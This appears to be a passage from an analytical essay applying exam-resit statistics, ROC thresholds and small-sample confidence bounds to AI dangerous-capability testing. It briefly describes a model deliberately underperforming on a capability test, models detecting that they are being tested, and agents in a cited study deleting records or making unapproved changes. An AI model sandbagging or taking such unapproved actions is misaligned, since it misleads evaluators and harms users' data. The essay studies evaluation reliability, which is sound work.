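AI developers have a worse version of the same problem, because there are few models to compare. *Latency-Response Theory Model* (2025) used 140 language models and checked how well samples of as few as 50 could estimate the properties of test questions. In a small sample, the estimated difficulty of a question that nearly every model gets wrong tends toward infinity. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* suggests using the probability that a model gives each possible answer, which some systems reveal and which contains more information than whether the model's answer was right.

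More models would help to calibrate the questions, but they wouldn't provide a suitable population for estimating accuracy, because AI models, unlike nurses, will probably be more capable next year than this year. A developer also needs to judge one particular model rather than a typical one. Kappa isn't useful for that. Lee, Hanson and Brennan (2000) explain in *Procedures for Computing Classification Consistency and Accuracy Indices with Multiple Categories* that chance agreement has no meaning for an individual test-taker.

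Developers could simulate a population instead. Lee and Harris describe a method for human exams that draws perhaps 100,000 simulated candidates from an assumed distribution of ability. For AI, however, the estimated error rate depends heavily on the distribution chosen. Suppose a test of a dangerous skill has an SEM of 4, a capability threshold at 60 and a trigger at 55. If the models' true scores average 40, with a standard deviation of 10, the test is right about 94 percent of the time. The same test is right about 80 percent of the time if the true scores average 55 with the same standard deviation.

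The error rates at stated capability levels don't depend on the population at all:

| Model's true score | Chance of setting off the trigger | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 1% | False alarm |
| 50 | 11% | False alarm |
| 55 | 50% | False alarm |
| 60 | 89% | Missed dangerous model |
| 65 | 99% | Missed dangerous model |

A developer could publish a table like this for each test. Readers could then use their own estimates of how likely each level is and how much harm each error would do. A simulated accuracy figure might still be a useful addition if the developer gave results for several assumed populations.

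Consistency is easier to measure directly in AI models than in people, because a developer can give the same model two equivalent sets of tasks without it remembering the first. The second set has to contain new tasks, though. A model that always succeeds on 60 of 100 tasks and always fails the other 40 would look perfectly consistent if it repeated them, because it would score 60 every time. But if those tasks were a random sample from a large pool, another sample would typically give a score about 5 marks higher or lower.

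A consistent result can also be wrong. In *Can I Take Another Dose?*, the most consistent model gave the same answer 93.6 percent of the time over repeated runs, but only 54.8 percent of its answers were right. A model that deliberately did badly on a dangerous-capability test could be just as consistent, and its true score would understate what it can do. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) notes that if a model can do this, every statement about its capability contains an error that nobody can measure. In the safety case it discusses, the developer therefore relies on controls that don't depend on the capability score, such as checking the code the model writes.

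## Allowing for repeated attempts

All the error rates so far assume that each candidate sits the exam once. Most licensing bodies let people who fail try again but don't retest people who pass. An unlucky candidate gets another chance while a lucky one keeps the license, so resits reduce false fails and increase false passes.

### Passing at least once in several attempts

Suppose a candidate has a chance p of passing on any one attempt. The chance of failing is 1 − p, and the chance of failing k times in a row is (1 − p)^k. So:

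chance of passing within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

On the invented exam, where the SEM is 4 and competence means a true score of 60, someone with a true score of 58 has a 0.31 probability of passing if the pass mark is 60. The probability of passing at least once in four attempts is 1 − 0.69^4, or 0.77. With the pass mark at 64, the probabilities are 0.07 for one attempt and 0.24 for four.

The next table follows 1,000 candidates with the mark at 60, if everyone who fails keeps trying and nobody learns anything between attempts.

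| Attempt | Qualified candidates who pass | Unqualified candidates who pass | Share of passes that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 813 | 28 | 3% |
| 2 | 36 | 19 | 34% |
| 3 | 9 | 13 | 60% |
| 4 | 3 | 9 | 77% |

After four attempts, 69 of the 138 unqualified candidates have passed, and only 2 qualified candidates are still failing. A late pass is weak evidence of competence because most of the people still trying are unqualified.

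Huynh (1990), in *Error Rates in Competency Testing When Test Retaking Is Permitted*, found that under fairly general conditions, if candidates can retake a test without limit, the chance of a false fail is zero and an unqualified candidate is certain to pass eventually.

McLachlan's *Likelihood of examination success relating to exam re-sits, timing and frequency*, a review for the NHS's training body, describes several simulations with more realistic limits on attempts. In Millman's 1989 simulation, a candidate whose true score was 5 percent below the required level had a 15 percent chance of passing on the first attempt and an 80 percent chance of passing within ten. Clauser and Nungester (2001) simulated an exam with a reliability of 0.92, on which 90 percent of candidates were competent. The false pass rate was 20 percent on one attempt and doubled after two resits, reaching the same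 rate as a single attempt at an exam with a reliability of 0.69. Clauser and colleagues found in 2006 that when a board adds attempts to reduce false fails, false passes rise disproportionately.

Medical students at Heidelberg could repeat each of their three exams twice. Möltner and colleagues estimate that 17 percent of unqualified students would pass all three exams without repeats, and 53 percent would pass with them. Repeats would also reduce the share of qualified students who fail from 3.5 to 0.2 percent. But only about 2 percent of the students were unqualified, so repeats would let through roughly one extra unqualified student in a class of 147.

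### Learning between attempts

These calculations assume that a candidate's true score never changes and that luck on one attempt is independent of luck on the next. Candidates who study for the resit break the first assumption. If the candidate with a true score of 58 gains 2 marks before each resit, they will reach the required level by the second attempt. They will almost certainly pass within four attempts, but only a pass on the first attempt would be false, and the chance of that is still 31 percent.

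The best evidence on learning comes from the exam for membership of the UK's Royal Colleges of Physicians, which had no limit on attempts. *Resitting a high-stakes postgraduate medical examination on multiple occasions* (McManus and Ludka, 2012) analyzed 70,856 attempts at Part 1 by 39,335 candidates. Average ability kept improving up to the tenth attempt, although by less each time. It improved up to the fourth attempt at Part 2 and the sixth at the clinical exam. Some candidates seemed to have a ceiling below the pass mark, so more attempts were unlikely to help them.

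Only part of the gain on a resit comes from learning. People who fail were unlucky on average, and their bad luck tends not to recur. McLachlan puts the typical gain at 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, and cites an estimate by Feinberg and colleagues (2015) that measurement error accounts for 0.14. Those figures come from different exams, but they suggest that more than half of the gain is real. Raymond, Swygert and Kahraman (2011), in *Measurement precision for repeat examinees on a standardized patient examination*, found that a US clinical exam measured about 5,000 repeat candidates as precisely as those who took it once, so unusually poor measurement probably doesn't explain the repeat candidates' large gains.

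In another study that McLachlan cites, candidates who had missed the pass mark by one SEM had an 83 percent chance of passing on their next attempt. On the invented exam, the chance would be 37 percent if candidates learned nothing between attempts.

Reused questions can break the assumption about luck. *When another assessment attempt is bad for progress* warns that candidates may benefit from seeing the same questions again. But in a trial McLachlan describes, 541 people who had failed a radiography exam were randomly given either the same paper or a new one, and those who got the same paper did not score higher. Feinberg and colleagues found that people tend to get the same questions wrong again. If so, an unqualified candidate who retakes a long knowledge exam is less likely to pass by luck than the formula assumes.

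### Attempt limits, averages and higher marks

A board can limit the number of attempts, average each candidate's scores, require a higher mark on resits, or set a higher mark for everyone from the start. The table compares these rules on the invented exam for two people near the required level, again assuming that neither learns between attempts. Under the averaging rule, a candidate passes once the average of all their scores so far reaches 60. Under the rising-mark rule, the pass mark goes up by 2.5 marks with each resit. This is a quarter of a standard deviation, the step that Clauser and Nungester considered.

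| Rule | Unqualified candidate (true score 58) passes | Qualified candidate (true score 62) fails |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, mark of 60 | 31% | 31% |
| Two attempts, mark of 60 | 52% | 10% |
| Four attempts, mark of 60 | 77% | 1% |
| Four attempts, average of 60 | 43% | 7% |
| Four attempts, rising mark | 43% | 12% |
| Four attempts, mark of 64 | 24% | 23% |

Averaging does well here because it uses all the evidence about each person, but it treats improvement as luck. Someone who scores 40, studies for a year and then scores 70 has an average of 55 and fails. McLachlan objects that this candidate fails because of an old exam.

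If the pass mark is higher on resits, two people can get the same score on the same paper and receive different results. Margolis and colleagues warn that this may raise concerns about equal protection, the US legal requirement to treat people in the same position alike. However, the board has different evidence about these two people. On the invented exam, someone who scores 62 on their first attempt is 81 percent likely to be competent. Someone who scores 56 and then 62 is only 49 percent likely to be, assuming they learned nothing between attempts.

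McManus and Ludka favor a pass mark that rises with each attempt, which they say could arguably also depend on how badly the candidate failed before. They call a fixed limit on attempts irrational because luck starts to help at the second attempt rather than the seventh. A limit of six would also have affected few people. Of the 10,951 candidates who passed all three parts of the physicians' exam, only 2.8 percent had needed more than six attempts at any part.

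A limit on attempts can be reasonable even though most lucky passes come early. On the invented exam, the fourth attempt passes about three unqualified people for each qualified one. If a false pass is 5.3 times as bad as a false fail and nobody learns between attempts, even the second attempt does more harm than good, because its 19 false passes outweigh the 36 false fails it corrects.

A lifetime ban is harder to defend. McManus and Ludka quote a court ruling on teachers in the US state of Georgia. The court called a permanent bar after six failures "arbitrary and capricious" because no further training could lift it.

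McLachlan's proposal for trainee GPs avoids that problem. He recommends at most four attempts, then at least one year of targeted training, preferably two, before at most two more attempts. He thinks candidates would see this as the fairest remedy. *Predicting fitness to practise events in international medical graduates* similarly suggests that medical regulators could use a waiting period with evidence of successful study. RCGP rules already allow the training authorities to extend a failing trainee's program or add support.

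The evidence for requiring training is stronger than the evidence for setting the number of attempts at four. McLachlan says that without retraining, anyone who passes after four attempts is likely to be a false pass. That is hard to reconcile with the finding that physicians were still improving at their tenth attempt. He concedes that the difference between four and six attempts is probably not meaningful.

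Raising the mark for everyone treats all candidates alike. With four attempts and a cost ratio of 5.3, the best mark on the invented exam rises from 62.5 to about 66. The total harm falls from 165 to about 116 per 1,000 candidates, because the people the board is least sure about take more exams, which gives it more evidence. But about a third of candidates would fail their first attempt, and the calculation leaves out the harm of making a competent doctor wait to resit.

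### Misusers who can keep trying

For dangerous tasks, the ability that matters in an AI model is often success within several tries. A patient needs a doctor who is competent every time, but someone using a model to break into a network may need it to work only once. If each try has an independent 3 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 50 tries is 1 − 0.97^50, or about 78 percent.

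That calculation applies only if the misuser can recognize a success and can keep trying after failures. A hacker usually knows at once whether a break-in has worked, but someone with 50 sets of instructions for making a toxin, one of them correct, may have no easy way to tell which one it is.

Researchers call the chance of at least one success in k tries pass@k. According to *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025), the measure comes from HumanEval, a coding benchmark. To estimate it for one task, testers run the task n times, count the successes, c, and calculate:

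pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, so the fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures. The estimate is unbiased (right on average) as long as k is no larger than n.

In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that the Anthropic model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts. The attack would take a human about 20 hours. Those ten attempts make 45 possible pairs, 21 of which contain only failures, so pass@2, the estimated chance of at least one success in two attempts, is 53 percent. By the same method, pass@5 is 92 percent.

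The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that a later version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, which gives a pass@2 of 87 percent. Ten runs are too few to estimate either rate precisely or to rule out that the two versions are equally capable. The simulation also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real attacker might not get five tries.

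People who want to rely on a model need a different measure, the chance that all k tries succeed. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) estimates both this and the chance of at least one success, using 20 runs of each of 507 business tasks. A model that succeeds on 70 percent of tries will almost certainly succeed at least once in five, but has only a 17 percent chance of succeeding on all five.

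### Tasks of uneven difficulty

A success rate of 3 percent is usually an average over many tasks, in which case the simple formula overstates how much repetition helps. Suppose a model always succeeds on 3 tasks out of 100 and always fails on the rest. Its success rate is 3 percent whether it gets one try at each task or 50.

The table shows less extreme cases. In the last column, the tasks' success rates follow a beta distribution, with most rates close to zero and a few much higher.

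| Tries per task | Solved if every task has a 3% rate | Solved if half have a 6% rate and half 0% | Solved if rates follow a beta distribution averaging 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| 10 | 26% | 23% | 20% |
| 50 | 78% | 48% | 43% |
| 500 | Nearly 100% | 50% | 70% |

A model soon solves the easy tasks, so extra tries at them add nothing, but it keeps failing the hard ones. Testers should therefore calculate pass@k for each task and then average the results, as *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends, instead of putting the average success rate into the formula.

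*More Bang for the Buck* (2026) and *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) derive how slowly the share of unsolved tasks falls with repeated tries. If the number of tasks with success rate p is proportional to p^(α − 1) when p is near zero, the unsolved share after k tries falls roughly in proportion to k^(−α). In the table's last column α is 0.3, so halving the unsolved share takes about ten times as many tries. If every task had a 3 percent success rate, halving it would take only about 23 more tries.

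Ten runs per task also can't establish pass@500 without further assumptions. A task with no successes in ten runs might have a success rate of 0 or 1 percent, and at 1 percent, at least one success in 500 tries is almost certain. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) studies how much a fixed number of runs per task can reveal, however many tasks there are.

Uneven difficulty is less reassuring if the misuser can switch targets. Someone who tries fifty tasks once each, picked at random from a large pool with an average success rate of 3 percent, has a 78 percent chance of at least one success, however much the tasks vary in difficulty. A tester therefore has to decide whether the threat is someone with a single goal or someone who would accept any of many.

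Switching can also mean rewording a request. For *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Many queries had a small chance of producing harmful instructions, and much of the risk came from the few with the highest chances. The researchers measured these chances in a small sample, fitted a line to the ten riskiest queries and extended it to predict how risky the worst query in a much larger set would be. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86 percent of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure.

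A factor of ten is a wide margin, since it could turn 3 percent into 30. Most of the experiments also used stand-ins for harm, such as the probability of one particular sentence. Still, a developer who asked each of the 900 queries once might see no harmful answer, and would have no forecast.

### Retesting a model until it looks safe

A developer who repeats a test and keeps the most reassuring result makes the same mistake as a licensing board that allows unlimited resits. The earlier test of a dangerous skill, with a threshold at 60 and a trigger at 55, misses a model exactly at the threshold 11 percent of the time. If the developer runs the test four times with fresh tasks and reports only the lowest score, the chance of missing the model rises to 36 percent, and with ten runs it rises to 67 percent.

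This can happen without anyone intending it. A team that gets an alarming result might suspect a fault in the setup, change the prompt and try again. It has less reason to look for faults after a reassuring result. No public record shows a developer retesting selectively, but outsiders would struggle to detect it if the developer published only the final run.

*No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) shows how easily a rerun can hide a problem. Khurdi ran nine models on 20 office tasks, for a total of 2,128 runs, and checked the databases afterward for damage such as deleted records or changes made without approval. For 13 combinations of model and task that sometimes caused damage, a single run missed the problem 80 percent of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the study, caused damage on only one task, in 5 of 32 runs. A developer who saw that damage and ran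 the task again would get a clean result 84 percent of the time. The developer would need 18 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing the damage at least once.

The remedy is to fix the number of runs and the setups in advance and to report every result. If the runs differ only by luck, the developer should average them. The average of four independent runs on the dangerous-skill test would miss a model at the threshold less than 1 percent of the time. If the setups differ, the highest score is usually a better guide to what a determined misuser could achieve, but it also causes more false alarms. A model with a true score of 50 would set off the trigger 11 percent of the time with one run and 36 percent of the time with the highest of four.

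## Choosing a screening threshold, from medical tests to AI triggers

Medical screening is more like testing AI models for dangerous skills than a licensing exam is, because a high score indicates a problem in both. Medicine has had a method for choosing the cutoff since the 1970s, but it relies on confirmed cases and on knowing how common the disease is. AI developers have few confirmed cases and know little about how common dangerous skills are.

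### The ROC curve

Sensitivity is the share of ill people a test flags, and specificity is the share of healthy people it clears. The false alarm rate is 1 − specificity. Lowering the cutoff raises both sensitivity and the false alarm rate, so a high sensitivity means little on its own.

In *Applications of ROC Analysis in Diagnostic Image Evaluation*, Metz (1979) simulated a reader who rates scans of 50 ill and 60 healthy people from 1 (almost certainly healthy) to 5 (almost certainly ill). Each row below shows what happens if the reader flags every scan with that rating or higher.

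| Lowest rating flagged | Ill people with this rating | Healthy people with this rating | Sensitivity | False alarm rate | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22 | 1 | 44% | 2% | 26 |
| 4 | 12 | 2 | 68% | 5% | 7.2 |
| 3 | 5 | 8 | 78% | 18% | 0.75 |
| 2 | 6 | 19 | 90% | 50% | 0.38 |
| 1 | 5 | 30 | 100% | 100% | 0.20 |

Plotting sensitivity against the false alarm rate gives the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, a name that comes from radar. The curve starts at the bottom left, where the reader flags nobody, and ends at the top right, where the reader flags everybody. The slope at each step is the gain in sensitivity divided by the increase in the false alarm rate. Flagging only the 5s adds 44 points of sensitivity and less than 2 points of false alarms, while lowering the threshold from 2 to 1 adds 10 points of sensitivity and 50 points of false alarms.

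Moving the cutoff gives a different point on the same curve, whereas a better test gives a higher curve. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) describes a study in which general radiologists read mammograms with and without two aids, a checklist and a computer's estimate of the chance of cancer. With the aids, their sensitivity rose from 67 to 80 percent at the same false alarm rate of 20 percent.

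### The slope rule

Suppose a doctor lowers the cutoff slightly. The harm this prevents is the extra share of ill people flagged × the base rate × the cost of a miss. The harm it adds is the extra share of healthy people flagged × (1 − the base rate) × the cost of a false alarm. The doctor should keep lowering the cutoff until the two are equal, which happens where:

slope = ((1 − base rate)/base rate) × (cost of a false alarm/cost of a miss)

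Peterson, Birdsall and Fox derived this rule in 1954 for detecting electronic signals. *Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Detection Performance in Medicine* (Metz, Starr and Lusted, 1976) derives it for medical scans by minimizing the average cost of a decision, and *Basic Principles of ROC Analysis* (Metz, 1978) takes the same approach. The slope at a given score is how many times more common that score is among ill people than among healthy ones, so the rule is equivalent to the pass-mark rule that compares a candidate's chance of being competent with the costs.

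If 5 percent of people are ill and a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the best slope is 19 × 1/100, or 0.19. On Metz's simulated test, every step down the ratings, including the last, has a slope above 0.19, so the doctor should flag everyone. The next table shows a check of this for 1,000 people, with each false alarm counted as one unit of harm.

| Lowest rating flagged | Misses | False alarms | Harm if a miss is 10 times as bad | Harm if a miss is 100 times as bad |
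|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28 | 16 | 296 | 2,816 |
| 4 | 16 | 48 | 208 | 1,648 |
| 3 | 11 | 174 | 284 | 1,274 |
| 2 | 5 | 475 | 525 | 975 |
| 1 | 0 | 950 | 950 | 950 |

If a miss is only 10 times as bad, the best slope is 1.9 and the doctor should flag the 4s and 5s.

As Metz and colleagues point out, doctors already make a judgment about these costs whenever they decide whether to call a scan positive.

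### When to skip the test

If a test's best cutoff flags everyone, the test does not help anyone decide. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer showed that a test is useful only when the chance of disease lies between two thresholds. Below the "testing threshold", the doctor should neither test nor treat, and above the "test-treatment threshold", the doctor should treat without testing.

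For Metz's simulated test and a cost ratio of 100, those thresholds are about 0.04 percent and 4.8 percent. The 5 percent base rate was just above the upper threshold. These figures assume that the test is free and harmless. Pauker and Kassirer also count the risks of the test itself, which would narrow the range. A more accurate test would be useful over a wider range.

### Rules that leave out the costs

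Many medical researchers choose the cutoff with the highest Youden index, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1. On Metz's simulated test, this means flagging the 4s and 5s, whatever the disease, its base rate or the harm from missing it.

Youden wrote in 1950 that his index treats the two errors as equally undesirable. Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, shows that this is true only if half of the people tested are ill. The index is highest where the slope of the curve is 1, and by the slope rule, choosing that threshold treats a miss as (1 − base rate)/base rate times as bad as a false alarm. A miss therefore counts as three times as bad as a false alarm if a quarter of the people are ill, and a third as bad if three quarters are. At a base rate of 5 percent the implied ratio is 19, and at 0.1 percent it is 999. Because more men than women have lung cancer, the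 index treats a missed case as less serious in men, and Smits finds it hard to imagine an oncologist who would agree.

Smits doesn't reject the index altogether. In a screening program for a rare disease, where a positive result only sends someone to a doctor, the high cost ratio implied by the index may be about right. But that would be a coincidence, so a program should check it.

Another common rule is to require a minimum sensitivity, such as 90 percent. This is easy to state and audit, and it doesn't require knowing the base rate. On Metz's simulated test, the reader would have to flag everyone rated 2 or above, including half of all healthy people. Compared with flagging only those rated 3 or above, this adds about 50 false alarms for each miss it prevents if 5 percent of people are ill, but about 525 if 0.5 percent are. A 90 percent requirement may therefore seem sensible in the first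 case but not in the second.

### Decision curves

People who disagree about the cost ratio may still be able to agree on whether to use a test. Vickers and Elkin proposed a way to check this in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). It starts from the lowest chance of disease at which a doctor would act. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, explain that a doctor who would do a biopsy at a 10 percent risk of cancer, but not below it, is treating a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. The method then calculates:

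net benefit = share of people correctly flagged − share wrongly flagged/cost ratio

A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of cost ratios. Two further lines show the net benefit of acting on everyone and on no one.

Vickers and colleagues consider men with a raised result on a blood test for prostate cancer, 10 percent of whom have the dangerous kind. Doctors usually offer all of them a biopsy. If a second test had a sensitivity of 40 percent and a specificity of 90 percent, it would flag 4 men with dangerous cancer and 9 without out of every 100. If missing a dangerous cancer is 9 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, the second test has a net benefit of 4 − 9/9 = 3 per 100 men, compared with 10 − 90/9 = 0 for a biopsy for everyone. If it is 19 times as bad, a biopsy for everyone has the higher net benefit, at 5.3 compared with 3.5 for the test.

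This test is the best choice only for doctors who think a missed cancer is between 2.25 and 13.5 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Doctors who put the ratio higher should offer everyone a biopsy, and those who put it lower should offer none. In the same example, using a statistical model that combines several markers is better than offering everyone a biopsy unless the ratio is above roughly 30 to 50. Most doctors could therefore agree to use the model without agreeing on a ratio.

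### One HIV cutoff for donors and patients

The manufacturers of HIV tests in the 1980s chose cutoffs for screening donated blood and published no reasons for them. They kept the same cutoffs when doctors began using the tests to diagnose people. Swets and colleagues point out that wrongly discarding a pint of blood is very different from wrongly suspecting that a person has HIV.

They also give estimates of how many people were infected in each of four groups. One widely used test had a sensitivity of 92 percent and a false alarm rate of 5 percent, and the slope of its curve at the cutoff was 1.2. The other columns follow from those figures.

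| Group | Infected per 100,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true | Implied cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk blood donors | 30 | 28 | 4,999 | 0.5% | 2,800 |
| High-risk blood donors | 95 | 87 | 4,995 | 1.7% | 880 |
| Military recruits | 150 | 138 | 4,993 | 2.7% | 550 |
| Methadone clinic visitors | 45,000 | 41,400 | 2,750 | 94% | 1 |

A test's positive predictive value is the share of its alarms that are true. It was below 3 percent in three of the four groups, even though the test gave the right result for well over 90 percent of the people in them. So few of those people were infected that a 5 percent error rate among the rest produced far more false alarms than true ones.

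For donated blood, it may well be reasonable to treat a miss as 2,800 times as bad as a false alarm. The cutoff wasted about 180 pints for each infected one it caught, which seems a small loss compared with infecting a patient. Treating the two errors as equally bad is harder to justify at a methadone clinic, where an infected person might go untreated and infect others. Nobody chose that ratio for the clinic, and it resulted from using the donors' cutoff on a group in which almost half the people were infected.

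A second test reduces the number of false alarms, but most of the remaining positive results can still be false. Swets (1992), in *The Science of Choosing the Right Decision Threshold in High-Stakes Diagnostics*, considered a company that screens its employees for HIV, which about 0.3 percent of them have. Six out of seven employees who tested positive on both the screening test and a confirmatory test would not be infected.

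The slope rule could have given each group its own cutoff, but the industry showed little interest. One drug company turned down software that would have let doctors calculate a suitable cutoff for its test. Commercial weather forecasters, by contrast, had used the formula since the 1970s.

### Too few dangerous models for a curve

Drawing an ROC curve requires a set of cases whose true state is known. Metz suggests that about 100 cases can be enough for rough conclusions, with similar numbers of ill and healthy people. The ill group should include the right mix of early and advanced disease, because early disease is harder to detect. The evidence that they are ill should be much more reliable than the test, and independent of it.

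AI developers can't draw a curve because too few models are clearly above a capability threshold, a shortage that also makes test questions hard to calibrate. They could include models that experts believe are above the threshold, but the experts probably base that belief partly on the same kinds of test.

Aircraft inspectors have a milder version of this problem. The only sure way to tell whether a piece of metal is cracked is to cut it up, and then it can't be used to test other inspectors. In the 1970s the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases and had more than 250 technicians inspect them. Swets and colleagues report that the technicians' false alarm rates ranged from zero to almost 100 percent. Without that study, the Air Force might not have known its inspections were so inconsistent. Developers can't run even one such study for a biological weapons threshold, because the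 conclusive test would be for an amateur to build a weapon with the model's help.

They can calculate part of the curve from the test's measurement error. Take the earlier test of a dangerous skill, with an SEM of 4 and a capability threshold at 60, and suppose that every dangerous model has a true score of 60 and every safe one has a true score of 50. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the slope rule gives these triggers:

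| Share of new models that are dangerous | Best slope | Best trigger | Dangerous models missed | Safe models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 55.0 | 11% | 11% |
| 5% | 0.19 | 52.3 | 3% | 28% |
| 20% | 0.04 | 49.8 | 0.6% | 51% |

The calculation leaves out every way the test could fail to measure the real danger, so the true error rates are probably higher. It still shows why a developer should not set a trigger once and keep it. The base rate of most diseases changes slowly, but the share of new models that are dangerous will tend to rise as capabilities grow. A developer who kept the trigger at 55 as that share rose would be treating a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm at first, then 19 times, then 4 times, which is the same way the HIV cutoff went wrong.

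Safe models will also score closer to the threshold as they improve. If their true scores were 56 instead of 50, the best trigger at a base rate of 5 percent would be 51.4, and it would flag 88 percent of the safe models. The test would then add very little, and the developer might as well apply the stronger safeguards to every new model, just as a doctor treats without testing when the probability of disease is above the test-treatment threshold. Anthropic followed similar reasoning when it applied stricter safeguards as a precaution because it could not tell whether its models had crossed a threshold.

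A third difficulty is that new models differ from old ones in more than skill. A curve based on last year's models might not apply to a model that uses tools differently or detects that it is being tested. Medicine has this problem too when a test moves to a new population, but human biology changes far more slowly than AI models do.

### A cap on dangerous cases among those cleared

A developer that can't settle how much worse one kind of error is than the other could instead limit the share of cleared cases that turn out to be dangerous, which statisticians call the false omission rate. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (Messoudi and Mansar, 2026) tested this approach with AI models that give a score instead of writing text. The models scored prompts, records of AI agents' actions, and search results. The aim was to clear as many cases as possible while keeping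 the false omission rate under a set limit.

They compared three ways of choosing the cutoff. One trusts the scores as probabilities, so that a cap of 5 percent means clearing everything the model scores below 0.05. Another takes a sample of cases with known answers and picks a cutoff that keeps to the cap on that sample. The third, Learn Then Test, adds a safety margin:

1. For a possible cutoff, count the cases in the sample that it would clear, and the harmful ones among them.
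2. Calculate the chance of seeing so few harmful cases if the true share were exactly at the cap.
3. Accept the cutoff if that chance is 10 percent or less, and go on to the next one. Stop at the first failure.
4. Use the accepted cutoff that clears the most cases. If there is none, clear nothing.

Messoudi and Mansar tried caps from 5 to 50 percent on 47 combinations of model and dataset, and checked the results on new cases. Taking the scores at face value broke the cap 42 percent of the time, and picking a cutoff from the sample broke it 52 percent of the time. The second result is expected, because a cutoff that only just keeps to the cap on one sample will exceed it on about half of the others. Learn Then Test broke the cap only 8 percent of the time, but it found no acceptable cutoff in 129 of 282 attempts, including 37 of the 47 attempts with a cap of 5 percent.

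This method is practical for filters on prompts or on an agent's actions, because developers make these decisions many times a day and can have people label thousands of examples. The guarantee holds only while new cases resemble the sample, and attackers will try to make theirs different. The scores also transferred poorly across datasets. One model's probabilities were off by about 3 percentage points on average on a set of prompts, but by 29 on a set of scientific documents.

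There are too few cases to apply Learn Then Test to triggers on whole models. Even if no cleared case is harmful, the method requires at least 45 cleared cases to support a cap of 5 percent, and 230 to support a cap of 1 percent. No developer has cleared 230 frontier models and then established that all of them were safe.

Like high accuracy, a cap can be too easy to meet when dangerous models are rare. If only 0.5 percent are dangerous, a developer could clear every model untested and stay under a 1 percent cap. In Messoudi and Mansar's datasets, 44 to 67 percent of cases were in the class the system was meant to catch, so clearing everything would have met only the loosest caps.

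A developer can still use a cap on the share of cleared models that are dangerous, but as a target based on an estimated base rate rather than as a guarantee. In the example with safe models at 50 and dangerous ones at 60, a trigger of 55 leaves 0.1 percent of cleared models dangerous if the base rate is 1 percent, 0.6 percent if it is 5 percent, and 2.9 percent if it is 20 percent. To stay under a cap of 0.5 percent at a 20 percent base rate, the developer would have to lower the trigger to just under 51. If the developer published its assumed base rate along with the cap, outsiders who think dangerous models are more common could work out how much lower the trigger should be.

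## Bounding an AI model's success rate from a few trials

To compare a model with a trigger, evaluators must estimate what the model can do, and for long or expensive tasks they often have ten runs or fewer. When the UK's AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated network attack, the model completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, each allowed up to 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text that models read and write). The success rate that matters for the trigger is the one the institute would have found after thousands of attempts, which corresponds to an exam candidate's true score. Ten attempts leave that rate very uncertain.

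### Exact limits on the success rate

Clopper and Pearson published the standard method for small samples in 1934. It gives a 95 percent confidence interval in three steps:

1. Count the runs and the successes.
2. For the upper limit, find the highest true rate at which so few successes would still happen 2.5 percent of the time.
3. For the lower limit, find the lowest true rate at which so many successes would still happen 2.5 percent of the time.

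For 3 successes in 10 runs, the limits are about 7 and 65 percent. AISI's result is therefore compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about one in 15 to nearly two in three.

A tester who only wants to know whether the model is below some line can ignore the lower limit and put the whole 5 percent on the upper one. This is easy to calculate if the model never succeeds. The chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n, where p is the true success rate, and setting that to 0.05 gives:

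upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model never succeeds in 10 runs, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its success rate is 26 percent. The bound falls to 9.5 percent after 30 runs without a success and 4.9 percent after 60. For larger samples, 3/n approximates it well, where n is the number of runs. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with formalizing this bound in 1983.

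Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 also had ten runs each at AISI's network attack, and neither finished it. A model with a true success rate of 26 percent would fail all ten runs 5 percent of the time, so the older models' true success rates may have been closer to Mythos Preview's than the observed rates of 0 in 10 and 3 in 10 are to each other.

### Why the usual formula fails

Most published error bars come from a simpler formula, which assumes that the observed rate follows a normal curve:

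observed rate ± 1.96 × √(observed rate × (1 − observed rate)/n)

The usual 95 percent confidence interval, the observed success rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is unreliable when there are few trials. If a model fails all ten trials, the observed rate and its estimated standard error are both 0, so the interval runs from 0 to 0, as if ten failures proved that the model can never succeed. With one success in ten, the lower limit is −9 percent, which is impossible for a success rate.

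*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommended the normal approximation at a time when most AI test results came with no error bars. The approximation works well on benchmarks with thousands of questions, but simulations in *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) showed that it is unreliable on small ones. Even with 100 questions, its 95 percent intervals contained the true rate only 92.5 percent of the time. The paper recommends two alternatives.

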